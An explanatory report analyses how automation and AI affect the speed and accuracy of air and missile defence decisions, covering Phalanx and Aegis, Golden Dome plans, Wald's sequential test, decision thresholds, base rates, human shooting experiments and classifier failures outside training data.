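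The Goalkeeper naval gun reportedly takes 5.5 seconds to automatically detect and destroy a sea-skimming missile travelling at twice the speed of sound. It opens fire when the missile is 1,500 metres away and finishes at 300 metres. The missile covers those 1,200 metres in less than 2 seconds, which leaves about 3.7 seconds for finding, ranking and aiming at it. The gun has to destroy the missile or set off its warhead, because a damaged missile may still have enough momentum to hit the ship. If an operator delayed the first round by one second, the missile would cross more than half of the firing distance before the gun fired.

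Phalanx also carries out the last step, assessment, which can go wrong even after a successful shot. During an exercise in 1989, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone. The drone was no longer dangerous, but the system still classified it as a threat and fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

### Aegis and rules written before the attack

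Phalanx applies a few simple tests close to its own ship. Aegis covers a much larger area, which may contain airliners and friendly aircraft, so its crew adapts the rules, called doctrine statements, to the place and the mission. Each statement sets how the system handles tracks with certain properties, such as a given speed, height, distance, direction or IFF response. Some statements only assign an identity to a track, and others start an engagement.

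A hypothetical rule might cover any track within 40 km, below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres per second that approaches from a direction with no airline routes. The crew writes and checks the rule in advance, then activates it when an attack seems likely. Aegis compares each track with the active rules as new data arrive. When a missile appears over the horizon and meets all the conditions, nobody has to identify it or choose a weapon at that point.

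The crew can still choose what happens when an object matches the rule. A match may produce only a proposal, or it may lead directly to a launch in Auto-Special, the most automatic setting. A captain might allow automatic launches only for low, fast objects from one direction and decide on everything else personally.

The captain still exercises judgement, but does so before the object appears. Deciding in advance leaves time to consult others and test the rule against past traffic, which no crew could do with a missile in the air. But the captain must decide without seeing the object, and so has to anticipate every innocent aircraft that might fit the rule's conditions.

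Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend a similar discipline for missile defence in space, and point to Israel's Home Front Command, which warns civilians of attacks. Its warnings can go out within seconds of a radar detection, with no person involved, because the command wrote the rules beforehand and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The comparison supports writing rules early, but the rules for firing need to be stricter, because a false engagement may destroy an airliner, while a false warning sends people to a shelter unnecessarily.

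### Why one faster step may change nothing

Automating one step leaves all the others as they were. The table gives an invented sequence of 60 seconds in three versions.

| Step | Crew makes every judgement | Machine classifies | Machine makes every judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a reliable track | 6 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Classify it | 20 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Identify it and obtain permission | 16 s | 16 s | 1 s |
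| Choose a weapon | 6 s | 6 s | 1 s |
| Launch and reach the target | 12 s | 12 s | 12 s |
| Total | 60 s | 41 s | 21 s |

Making classification twenty times as fast shortens the whole sequence by less than a third. If a total of T seconds includes a step of t seconds, making that step k times as fast reduces the total to T − t + t/k. Even if classification were instant, the sequence would still take 40 seconds. In the last column, the radar and the interceptor take up 18 of the remaining 21 seconds, and better decision-making software cannot shorten either.

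Whether the saving matters depends on the time budget. The three versions take 48, 29 and 9 seconds to reach launch. The ship in the earlier example had a budget of 83 seconds against the subsonic missile and 26 against the supersonic one. All three versions are fast enough against the subsonic missile, but only the fully automated one is fast enough against the supersonic missile. Automating classification alone saves 19 seconds, which does not change the result in either case but gives the crew facing the subsonic missile more time to check the classification.

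When steps overlap, automating one of them may save no time overall. Suppose the crew asks headquarters for permission as soon as it has a track, and the answer takes 36 seconds. The crew spends 20 of those seconds classifying the object. If a machine classifies it in one second, the crew still has to wait the full 36 seconds for an answer.

The value of automation can therefore depend on communications. Hew shows that the required speed of a link depends on what it carries. A spoken order contains very little information. A map of moving objects needs several regularly updated numbers for each object, and pictures and video need far more data. At a million bits per second, a 200-bit position report takes a fraction of a millisecond to send, but an uncompressed colour image of a million pixels takes 24 seconds. Compression helps, but a distant commander on a poor link may still receive the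 machine's conclusion long before the evidence needed to check it.

Getting permission to act can take longer than sending any message. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, the base detected them but could not establish what they intended, and nobody had the authority to act. A faster radar or classifier would not have given anyone that authority. Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who is responsible for buying the U.S. Army's missile defences, said in a public interview, CSIS's *Strategic Landpower Dialogue* (2026), that the Army was not yet comfortable using interceptors that physically strike drones over the United States. The Army uses many electronic warfare systems there instead.

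### AI in fire control: what is in service and what is planned

The U.S. Army has already fielded the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which shortens several steps at once by connecting radars and launchers that used to work as separate sets. Williams (2026), in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, explains that it combines their data into one picture of the sky and determines the most effective weapon for each threat. A battery can then begin an engagement using a track from another radar that detected the object before the battery's own radar did. Williams, who is technical director of the office that manages IBCS, gives no measured time savings and attributes none of these functions to AI. Williams separately describes a function that the Army has only prototyped in tests, in which IBCS traces an incoming missile back to its launch point and passes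 the location to offensive weapons.

The Army was still planning how to use AI in fire control when Lozano described the work in Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). It would first list what operators do at each IBCS terminal and which data prompt them to act. It would then write down how those data lead to a decision and build algorithms that follow the same steps. At certain points, the software would have to return the decision to a person because it would lack the authority to continue.

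The main reason Lozano gave was manpower. A launcher typically needs a crew of two or three soldiers, and the Army wanted sites that would need a visit only every couple of weeks. Having fewer operators does not necessarily make the defence faster. If one person had to make the decisions that the software passed back from several launchers, those decisions could queue up during a large attack, as the twenty drones did at a single console.

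An algorithm that classifies in a millisecond saves no time if the launcher cannot read its output. By July 2026, Lozano was telling companies with a new AI fire control algorithm to take it to an Army laboratory in Alabama before asking for a meeting. He would discuss its performance and price only after they had shown there that it could exchange data with the Army's own systems. He told CSIS that experience in Europe and the Middle East had made him cautious. Equipment that its makers had described as interoperable did not work together when it reached the troops, and soldiers waited while engineers rewrote the software.

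Some newer software has reached military exercises. Vincent (2026), in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*, reported that Anduril's command-and-control platform, Lattice, was new to a series of American counter-drone demonstrations in September 2026. An exercise lets the military try such a product against real drones, but on a range and with advance knowledge that an attack is coming.

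The largest plans are for Golden Dome, the proposed defence of the United States with sensors and weapons on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Defense One (2025) obtained slides from an industry day that included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". The argument for AI was that an attack could be much larger than the dozen or so missiles that planners had expected from North Korea or Iran. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, goes further in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025), arguing that massed and hypersonic attacks leave too little time for human decisions, so machines must run the defence.

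In August 2026, Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reported a more flexible proposal from General Michael Guetlein, the programme's head, under which operators could set the amount of automation "from none to fully automated" and increase it as the fighting sped up. Guetlein wanted AI mainly to combine data from many kinds of sensor, but the system would also have to choose the best weapon for each threat, direct the shot and assess the result.

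Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome and write from an industry perspective, accept that people cannot approve every shot in a large attack. They object that Guetlein's dial leaves open who turns it, on what evidence, and what happens if an enemy learns to trigger it. Turning the dial also takes time, and the American Physical Society's figures for a fast-burning North Korean missile left none for a decision unless the United States bought many more interceptors. An operator who has to recognise the attack and then turn the dial will miss the best moment to fire. The decision for interceptions that early is therefore which setting to leave on in peacetime, when most unusual tracks are not attacks.

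They also claim, perhaps too strongly, that the government has bought sensors and interceptors but not the rules and tests that should connect them. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), nine companies are helping to develop the command network, and the first two large tests were meant to validate its software and new links between sensors and weapons. Officials called the tests promising but released few details. The tests are evidence that work on the connections has begun, but they don't show whether the finished system could pick the right targets in a real attack.

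### Interceptions in the Red Sea and the Middle East

The number of interceptions in combat reveals little about how much speed is worth unless we also know how the defence was controlled and how much time remained. American warships shot down hundreds of Houthi drones in the Red Sea. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the ships won every engagement, although their interceptors cost a hundred times as much as the drones. This record is weak evidence for automatic fire because slow drones leave time for people to judge. In the earlier example, a drone detected at 15 km left the crew about four minutes, so a defence that took a minute longer would usually have done just as well.

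The ballistic missile engagements are more informative because a person evidently took part in them. The officers told *60 Minutes* that a captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot. The success of these engagements suggests that a prepared crew can sometimes decide within that time when machines do the tracking and calculations. It does not show how often a crew would manage this, or how well it would do with several missiles arriving together.

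The case that comes closest to showing the value of speed occurred on 30 January 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely used its last-ditch gun, the Phalanx, to stop a cruise missile about a mile away. At 300 metres per second, the missile would have been about 5 seconds from impact. If an operator had started to examine it only then, the gun would probably have fired too late. But a missile at that speed could have been above the ship's horizon for well over a minute. Whether the crew needed a faster decision in the last seconds or an earlier decision depends on when the ship's radar first detected the missile and what the crew did next.

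The mode is known in an older case from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards a group that included the American battleship Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar. The Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the battleship, though nobody was hurt. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down a Silkworm with a Sea Dart missile, and the Phalanx played no part in stopping the attack.

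Claims about the 2026 war with Iran need the same care. At the CSIS event that July, the moderator, Tom Karako, said that Coyote, a small interceptor used against drones, was shooting down targets in the Middle East. His remark is evidence that Coyote can hit drones in combat, but we can't tell from it whether a person approved each shot or whether another ten seconds would have made any difference.

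To judge what a slower defence would have achieved, an analyst would need to know when the defence fired and the latest it could have fired and still succeeded. Suppose the ship in the earlier example hits the subsonic missile 10 km away. It could have waited another 35 seconds and still hit the missile at 2 km, so a crew that needed 20 more seconds would also have succeeded, though with less time for a second shot. Comparing the two modes' success rates would not settle the question, because if captains switch to automatic mode mainly for the most dangerous attacks, it could have the worse record even where it saves ships.

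## What an earlier decision costs in accuracy

A defence system that fires ten seconds earlier does so without the sensor data from those ten seconds. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how quickly evidence builds up and how much the decision requires. The standard statistical method for calculating this loss scores each sensor reading by how strongly it favours one answer over the other.

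### Adding up the evidence

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed the method in 1943 for testing munitions. An inspector had to decide whether a batch of shells met its specification while testing as few shells as possible. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) describes a procedure in which the inspector adds up the evidence after each test and stops once it is strong enough to accept or reject the batch, instead of fixing the number of tests in advance.

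An air defence system can do the same with a track. Each sensor reading, or look, has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that reading if the object is hostile divided by its probability if the object is friendly. A ratio of 2 means that a hostile object is twice as likely to produce the reading. The ratios of independent looks multiply, so their logarithms add, and the system can keep a running total. It declares the object hostile when the total reaches an upper threshold A, declares it friendly when the total falls to a lower threshold B, and otherwise takes another look. The thresholds are:

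A = log[(1 − β) ÷ α]

B = log[β ÷ (1 − α)]

Here α is the acceptable share of friendly objects declared hostile, and β is the acceptable share of hostile objects declared friendly. The logarithms are natural. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, a course text, notes that the thresholds depend only on these two error rates and not on the sensor. A poor sensor takes longer to reach them than a good one.

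Suppose a radar gives each track a score once a second. Friendly aircraft score 0 on average and hostile ones score 1, but readings scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The two groups overlap so much that a judgement based on one reading would be wrong 31 per cent of the time. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the reading minus 0.5.

For a 5 per cent rate of each kind of error, the thresholds are 2.94 and −2.94. If the first four readings are 1.2, 0.4, 2.1 and 1.6, they add 0.7, −0.1, 1.6 and 1.1 to the total. The total reaches 3.3 at the fourth reading, and the system declares the aircraft hostile. If the commander had asked for an error rate of 1 per cent, the threshold would have been 4.6 and the system would have needed more readings.

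A hostile aircraft adds 0.5 to the total at an average look, so the expected number of looks is roughly the distance to the threshold divided by 0.5. The exact expression allows for the few cases in which the total reaches the wrong threshold:

expected looks = [(1 − β)A + βB] ÷ 0.5

The table compares the results with a test that always takes the same number of looks.

| Error rate of each kind | Thresholds | Expected looks | Looks if fixed in advance |
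|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±2.94 | 5.3 | 11 |
| 1% | ±4.60 | 9.0 | 22 |
| 0.1% | ±6.91 | 13.8 | 39 |

Stopping early on the clear cases saves more than half the looks. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer looks on average. The total usually ends slightly beyond the threshold, which the formula does not account for, so a real system would need slightly more looks than the table gives and make slightly fewer errors.

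With one look a second, reducing the error rate from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes an average of 8.5 more seconds. In the earlier example, the crew had about 73 seconds to decide on the subsonic missile, which was easily enough for the extra looks. The crew facing the supersonic missile had 16 seconds, and because 13.8 looks is only an average, some tracks will need many more.

A system with a deadline therefore needs a rule for tracks still undecided when time runs out. It can declare the object hostile if the total is above zero and friendly if below. According to TU Berlin, this usually adds a negligible number of errors if the deadline allows at least twice the expected number of looks. For an error rate of 1 per cent, that would be 18 looks, slightly more than the supersonic missile allows. If late detection leaves time for only four looks, no choice of thresholds can bring both error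 rates below 16 per cent.

Faster machines can ease this trade-off, because automation makes decisions less accurate only if it shortens the time spent observing the target. Suppose new software saves 5 seconds in another step, such as choosing a weapon. The ship could fire 5 seconds sooner with the same error rate and meet the supersonic missile 4.25 km away instead of 2 km. It could also fire at the same moment as before and use the 5 seconds for more looks at the target, reducing the error rate from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

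A better sensor can improve both speed and accuracy. If the average scores of hostile and friendly aircraft were two standard deviations apart instead of one, each look would provide four times as much evidence, so the system would need only about a quarter as many looks for the same accuracy.

### Looks that share an error

These figures hold only if the looks are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in the next no more likely. Errors from random noise in a radar receiver may be close to independent, but other errors last as long as the track. If an aircraft's transponder is broken, it will not answer any IFF query, so ten unanswered queries provide no more information than one. A classifier with a gap in its training data may misjudge the same aircraft at every look.

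Suppose the errors of any two looks have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Then n looks contain as much evidence as this number of independent ones:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between looks, ρ, is 0.2, twenty looks provide as much information as about 4.2 independent looks, and adding looks cannot raise that number above 5. With the same radar scores as before, twenty independent looks would give an error rate of 1.3 per cent. Twenty correlated looks give 15 per cent, and adding more cannot bring the rate below 13 per cent.

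When a sequential test wrongly treats these looks as independent, the total passes the threshold as usual, with no sign of the mistake. A system set for an error rate of 0.1 per cent is then wrong more than 13 per cent of the time. According to TU Berlin, using the standard thresholds on dependent data can produce errors "orders of magnitude above target".

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. A different kind of sensor can therefore help more than further looks with the same one. In the example, adding a camera that is as informative as the radar but has unrelated errors would lower the limit from 13 per cent to less than 6.

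Often nobody knows how strongly the errors of two sensors are correlated. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) identifies the strategy with the best guaranteed result when each source is well understood but the correlation between them is unknown. When there are two possible actions and two possible states, such as firing or holding fire at an object that is either hostile or friendly, that strategy is to use one source and ignore the others.

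That policy is right only for someone who wants protection against the worst possible correlation between the sensors' failures. Engineers who have measured how often the radar and the camera fail together can safely use both. If nobody has measured this, agreement between them may be much weaker confirmation than it seems.

### How certain to be before firing

The sequential test takes the acceptable error rates as given. A commander can derive the standard for firing from the harm each error would do. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, given all the evidence so far. C_F is the harm from a false engagement, and C_H is the harm from a missed threat.

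Firing does harm if the object is friendly, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_F. Holding fire does harm if the object is hostile, so its expected cost is pC_H. Firing is the better choice when (1 − p)C_F is less than pC_H, which is the same as:

p > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_H)

If firing on a non-hostile object is as bad as missing a threat, the defence should fire when the object is more likely than not to be hostile. If missing a threat is worse, it should fire at a lower probability. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), written for the Pentagon's joint air and missile defence organisation, applies this kind of reasoning to identification.

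The formula assumes that a shot always stops an attacker and that an attacker always succeeds if nobody shoots. If the interceptor works only 80 per cent of the time, firing prevents less harm, so C_H should be multiplied by 0.8. A second layer of defence that might stop the attacker later also reduces C_H. Both changes raise the threshold.

Suppose an aircraft approaching a crewed ship may be hostile or may be a friendly fighter. If the loss of the fighter and its crew counts as 1, and a hit on the ship, with hundreds of people on board, counts as 9, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If the captain thinks the aircraft is 20 per cent likely to be hostile and has to decide immediately, firing is the better choice under the formula, even though the aircraft is probably friendly.

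If the ship is replaced by an expendable drone that carries a missile for its own defence, losing the drone counts as 0.01, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 1.01, or 99 per cent. The drone should hold fire in almost every doubtful case, even though an attacker will sometimes destroy it. Larry Lewis, a defence analyst quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, calls this "tactical patience". An uncrewed machine can wait, or move closer for a better identification, at a risk that a crew could not reasonably take. But if the drone is guarding a crewed ship, a missed threat counts as the loss of the ship, and the threshold falls back to 10 per cent.

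The values of 1, 9 and 0.01 are invented, and no calculation can supply the right ones. If the aircraft approaching the ship might be an airliner, and the captain counts the loss of an airliner as 20, the threshold for firing rises from 10 per cent to 69 per cent. People can reasonably disagree about these values, but any system that fires automatically has a threshold built in, even if nobody wrote it down.

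### The value of waiting

The threshold applies when the captain has to decide now. Until the last moment when firing can still succeed, the captain can also wait for more evidence. If waiting did no harm, it could never be worse than deciding at once, because the captain could ignore any new evidence. The best policy would then be to use the whole time budget.

In practice, waiting can cost the ship its second shot or delay its response to other attackers. The value of waiting is therefore:

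expected loss from deciding now − expected loss from deciding later

The second term has to include any harm from the delay. Suppose the captain of the crewed ship can fire now or wait for a camera image that correctly identifies 95 per cent of both friendly and hostile aircraft. As in the earlier example, each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. Firing now leaves time for a second attempt, which raises the chance of stopping an attacker to 96 per cent. If the captain waits, there is time for only one attempt. For simplicity, any friendly aircraft the ship fires at is destroyed.

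| Probability that the aircraft is hostile | Expected loss if the ship fires now | Expected loss if it waits for the image |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.49 | 1.64 |

If the chance that the aircraft is hostile is 20 per cent, waiting for the image is still clearly better than firing immediately. Most of the loss from firing immediately comes from the 80 per cent chance of destroying a friendly aircraft, which contributes 0.80. Waiting cuts this to 0.04. It also adds 0.09 because the ship spares a few hostile aircraft, and it raises the loss from failed shots from 0.07 to 0.34 because later shots are less likely to succeed.

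When the chance that the aircraft is hostile is 80 per cent, waiting for the image more than triples the expected loss. Even if the image suggested that the aircraft was friendly, the chance that it was hostile would still be 17 per cent, which is above the threshold for firing. The captain would therefore fire whatever the image showed, so waiting would give up the second attempt for evidence that could not change the decision.

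The same reasoning applies to automatic mode. A system that fires as soon as the probability passes the threshold fires too early if another second of tracking might clear the aircraft and would not endanger the interception. Its designers could have it keep tracking until the expected harm from delay exceeds the expected gain from another look. The system would then need a reliable estimate of its deadline for firing, because even a small error in the missile's estimated speed or the interceptor's flight time could make it wait too long and miss the threat.

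### Nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights

The probability that an object is hostile depends on the base rate as well as on the sensor evidence. The base rate is the share of all observed objects that are in fact hostile. The two combine most simply as odds:

odds that the object is hostile = odds from the base rate × likelihood ratio of the evidence

The 2003 Iraq war shows how much the first factor can matter. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile engaged.

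If a system raises an alarm for 99 per cent of hostile missiles and 0.1 per cent of friendly aircraft, nine missiles would produce about 9 alarms and 41,000 friendly flights would produce 41. Only 18 per cent of the alarms would be true. In a raid of 100 missiles, with 100 friendly aircraft in the sky, the same system would raise 99 true alarms and probably no false ones.

The calculation is illustrative, and its error rates are invented. The figure of 41,000 may be too high, because not every sortie passed a Patriot battery, or too low, because several batteries could observe the same aircraft many times. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a million independent observations would produce 1,000 false alarms. But repeated observations of one aircraft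 share many of their errors, so neither total is a good estimate of the false alarms a real system would have raised.

In the war, Patriot fired at friendly aircraft in two incidents, far fewer than 41. But those aircraft were two of the eleven targets it engaged. The error rate per flight was tiny, yet a large share of the engagements were false because there were so few missiles to shoot at.

A low base rate also makes each decision slower. With the radar scores from the sequential test, each look at an attacker adds an average of 0.5 to the total. Starting from odds of 4,500 to one against, the system would need about 17 looks to reach even odds that the object was hostile. If half of the objects in the sky were hostile, it would start at even odds.

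Whether a crew should fire at an alarm that is only 18 per cent likely to be true depends on how much worse it is to miss a missile than to shoot down a friendly aircraft. The crewed ship's threshold is 10 per cent, so its crew should fire, but following that rule throughout the war would have destroyed 41 friendly aircraft. A commander who finds this unacceptable either considers losing a friendly aircraft more than about a fifth as bad as missing a missile, or needs better evidence before firing.

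The base rate can also change within minutes. A setting that suits a heavy missile attack may be dangerous an hour later, when the only aircraft overhead are friendly ones returning from missions. If the system keeps using the old base rate, its probabilities will be wrong even if the sensors and the classifier work perfectly.

### Experiments on shooting at friends and foes

People who must decide quickly whether to shoot also trade accuracy for speed. Psychologists often describe such choices with the drift diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, much as in Wald's test. The distance between the thresholds represents how much evidence the person requires.

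Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017), in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, fitted the model to four experiments with 56, 116, 38 and 108 students. Each student saw pictures of men holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone, and pressed a button to shoot or not to shoot. The estimated distance between the students' thresholds was 1.36 when they had 850 milliseconds to respond, 1.10 when they had 750, and 1.04 and 0.99 in the two experiments that allowed 630. Each experiment used a separate group of students, but the thresholds were closer together when the time limit was shorter, as the model predicts.

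The students earned 10 points for shooting an armed man and lost 40 for sparing one. They earned 5 points for sparing an unarmed man and lost 20 for shooting one. Wrongly shooting therefore scored 25 points less than holding fire, and wrongly holding fire scored 50 points less than shooting, so the best policy was to shoot when the chance that the man was armed exceeded 25 ÷ 75, or one in three. According to the model, the students did lean towards shooting before they had seen any evidence.

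*How speed impacts threat assessment in lethal force decisions* (Biggs, Pettijohn and Sherwood, 2023) reports two experiments in which participants under time pressure settled for less evidence but processed it no faster. They also judged threats confidently after seeing them for only 30 milliseconds, so an operator's confidence may be a poor guide to whether a quick look was enough.

The clearest measurement of how extra time affects accuracy comes from a task without weapons. In *Secondary motor integration as a final arbiter in sensorimotor decision-making*, 43 people judged whether an unclear, changing image showed a face or a car. Raising the time limit from 1 second to 1.6 seconds increased their average response time from 654 to 873 milliseconds and their accuracy from 78 to 84 per cent. The same people did both versions, so differences in ability cannot explain the result. Air defence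 operators usually have more time and must read several displays, so the size of the gain may be different for them.

The mix of friends and foes also affects human errors. Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, had students with infrared guns search a building where assistants played foes, who wore hats, and friends, who did not. In results from seven students, the share of friends they shot was 3.6 per cent when 11 per cent of the people they met were foes, 4.8 per cent when half were, and 23.5 per cent when 89 per cent were.

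In a second experiment, 13 students saw a person appear in a doorway every four seconds. The direction of the person's cap showed whether they were a friend or a foe. The students shot 32.7 per cent of friends when most of the people were foes, but 1.2 per cent when most were friends. Students who fired faster also shot more friends, with a correlation of −0.64 between response time and errors.

Wilson and colleagues argue that repeated firing had become a habit that the students could not always stop in time, even when they recognised a friend. Some of this increase could be sensible, since less evidence is needed to conclude that someone is a foe when most people are, but the students could see the cap clearly. If the same habit forms at a console, a long series of correct approvals during a large raid could make an operator more likely to approve a mistaken shot.

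Trained soldiers make these errors too. Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017), in *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, tested 20 infantry soldiers with live ammunition. Targets appeared for 600 milliseconds, and the position of a white line showed whether to shoot. After watching a documentary about trains, the soldiers shot at 32 per cent of the targets they should have spared. After 49 minutes of a tiring computer task, they shot at 48 per cent, though their aim was no worse. Soldiers who shot faster made more of these errors after the tiring task, but there was no significant link between speed and errors after the documentary.

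Unclear evidence had a similar effect on 79 U.S. soldiers in virtual reality. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty in military personnel*, Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) asked the soldiers to tell friends from enemies by their camouflage. They wrongly shot 11 to 12 per cent of friends when the patterns were clear and 27 to 29 per cent when they were blurred together. The soldiers leaned further towards shooting when in doubt, rather than holding fire.

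In one of the two sessions, the soldiers received an electric shock for every mistake, whether they had shot a friend or spared an enemy. They decided sooner and felt less confident, but did not become more inclined to shoot. The penalty was the same for both errors, so it gave them no reason to prefer one. By contrast, in *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, the threat of a shock made people faster and more accurate when they were supposed to shoot. In the larger of its two experiments, the threat also made them more likely to shoot when they should have held fire.

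Skill can improve speed and accuracy together. *Not according to plan* found that experts at a national shooting competition reversed the usual trade-off and fired at fewer forbidden targets than less skilled competitors did. In terms of Wald's test, an expert may get more evidence from each look, as a better sensor does. But the study compared different people, so the experts might still have been more accurate if they had taken longer.

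## What a machine's verdict is worth outside its training

A machine's verdict is reliable only for the objects and conditions that the machine's training data or written rules cover. More looks at a target may not help if the classifier's training data contained nothing like that target.

A rule-based classifier covers the cases its designers wrote down. If its rule labels every low, fast object a cruise missile, it will also label a friendly jet flying low and fast a cruise missile, unless somebody wrote an exception. Patriot made this kind of error in 2003, when it misclassified a friendly jet as a missile. Engineers can at least read the rules and look for such gaps.

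A learned classifier covers the mix of objects, viewing angles, backgrounds and sensors in its training data. Engineers cannot read its limits off the finished network, so they have to find them by testing. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of military decision-support software have moved from writing rules by hand to training on data.

### From a radar echo to a confidence score

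A long-range radar commonly reduces a target's echo to a one-dimensional profile of how strongly the target reflects at each distance along the line of sight. According to *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026), this makes real-time processing easier but loses fine detail. The profile of an aircraft also depends on whether the radar sees its nose or its side.

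*Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024) describes how a neural network classifies a sensor image. The network passes the image through layers of filters that pick out patterns typical of the classes it has learned. It joins the results into one list of numbers, and further layers turn this list into a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

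Many classifiers calculate that score with a formula called softmax. The network first gives the object a raw score for each class, and softmax converts the raw scores into shares of 100 per cent:

confidence in a class = e^(raw score for that class) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

Suppose a classifier gives an object raw scores of 8 for missile, 3 for drone and 2 for aircraft. Its confidence in "missile" is 99 per cent. An unfamiliar object that fits all three classes badly might get 1, −4 and −5. Each score is 7 points lower, but the confidence depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same, so it is again 99 per cent. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) gives this property as a reason why such classifiers are overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier also has to put every input into one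 of its trained classes, so it cannot answer "none of these".

Confidence can also be high because an object is extreme. In the earlier sequential test, friendly aircraft had an average radar score of 0 and hostile ones an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 1. If friendly and hostile aircraft are equally common, an object that scores 8 comes out as 99.9 per cent likely to be hostile. But hostile aircraft practically never score 8 either, because that is seven standard deviations above their average. The 99.9 per cent means only that the score fits "hostile" less badly than it fits "friendly". *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) illustrates the same effect with a network that learns to separate three clusters of points but is overconfident in regions far from all of them.

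Unknown objects that resemble a known class also cause trouble. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that networks often assign them unjustifiably high confidence.

### Where the gaps come from

Militaries keep many details of their systems secret, so most of the evidence comes from public tests on vehicles, small drones and simulated aircraft. These tests show how recognition software fails when conditions change, but they can't show how often a particular air defence system would fail in combat.

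Some gaps in training data exist because examples of a threat are rare or secret. A developer can hire a civilian vehicle to record on radar, but usually can't get an enemy's newest missile. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies on recognising targets in radar images still rely on MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles from the 1990s. They spent nearly two years building a larger set with 40 types of vehicle, all civilian. In their tests, accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of training images halved.

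Simulation can supply the missing examples, but simulated echoes differ from real ones. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, a study from U.S. Navy and Air Force laboratories, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicles, with heavy random noise added. The networks averaged 94 per cent accuracy on simulated images and 79 per cent on real images of the same vehicles from similar angles. Without the added noise, accuracy on real images was between 11 and 26 per cent. The researchers used real images to choose the amount of noise, so a developer who has no real images of a threat might do worse.

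A change of terrain can reduce accuracy much more. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on vehicles from the ATRNet-STAR set in two simple landscapes and tested it in three cluttered ones. Accuracy fell from 96.8 to 22.8 per cent. Shaya then blanked out the vehicles and trained a network on the backgrounds alone. It identified the missing vehicle in 75.6 per cent of images from the familiar landscapes, so much of the original score could have come from the surroundings. In the new landscapes, the background misled the original network, and showing it only the vehicle raised accuracy to 30.8 per cent. Researchers had warned of this shortcut in the older MSTAR data in 2004, but it remains in the newer set. A network with prior training on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

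A radar pointed up at an aircraft picks up less clutter than one pointed down at a factory yard, so this shortcut may matter less in air defence. Low-flying drones are an exception. Lenhard, Kels and Koch tested software that finds drones in thermal video (*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, 2026). One detector missed 12 per cent of drones in scenes over water but 68 per cent in urban scenes. It also missed 65 per cent of drones whose temperature was close to that of their surroundings, and 38 per cent of the others.

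Bad weather may cause further errors that common tests don't measure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that two large collections of thermal drone videos contain no adverse weather. Even without it, the best tracking software scored 67.7 per cent on one collection and 35.9 per cent on the other, which has smaller drones and more complex scenes.

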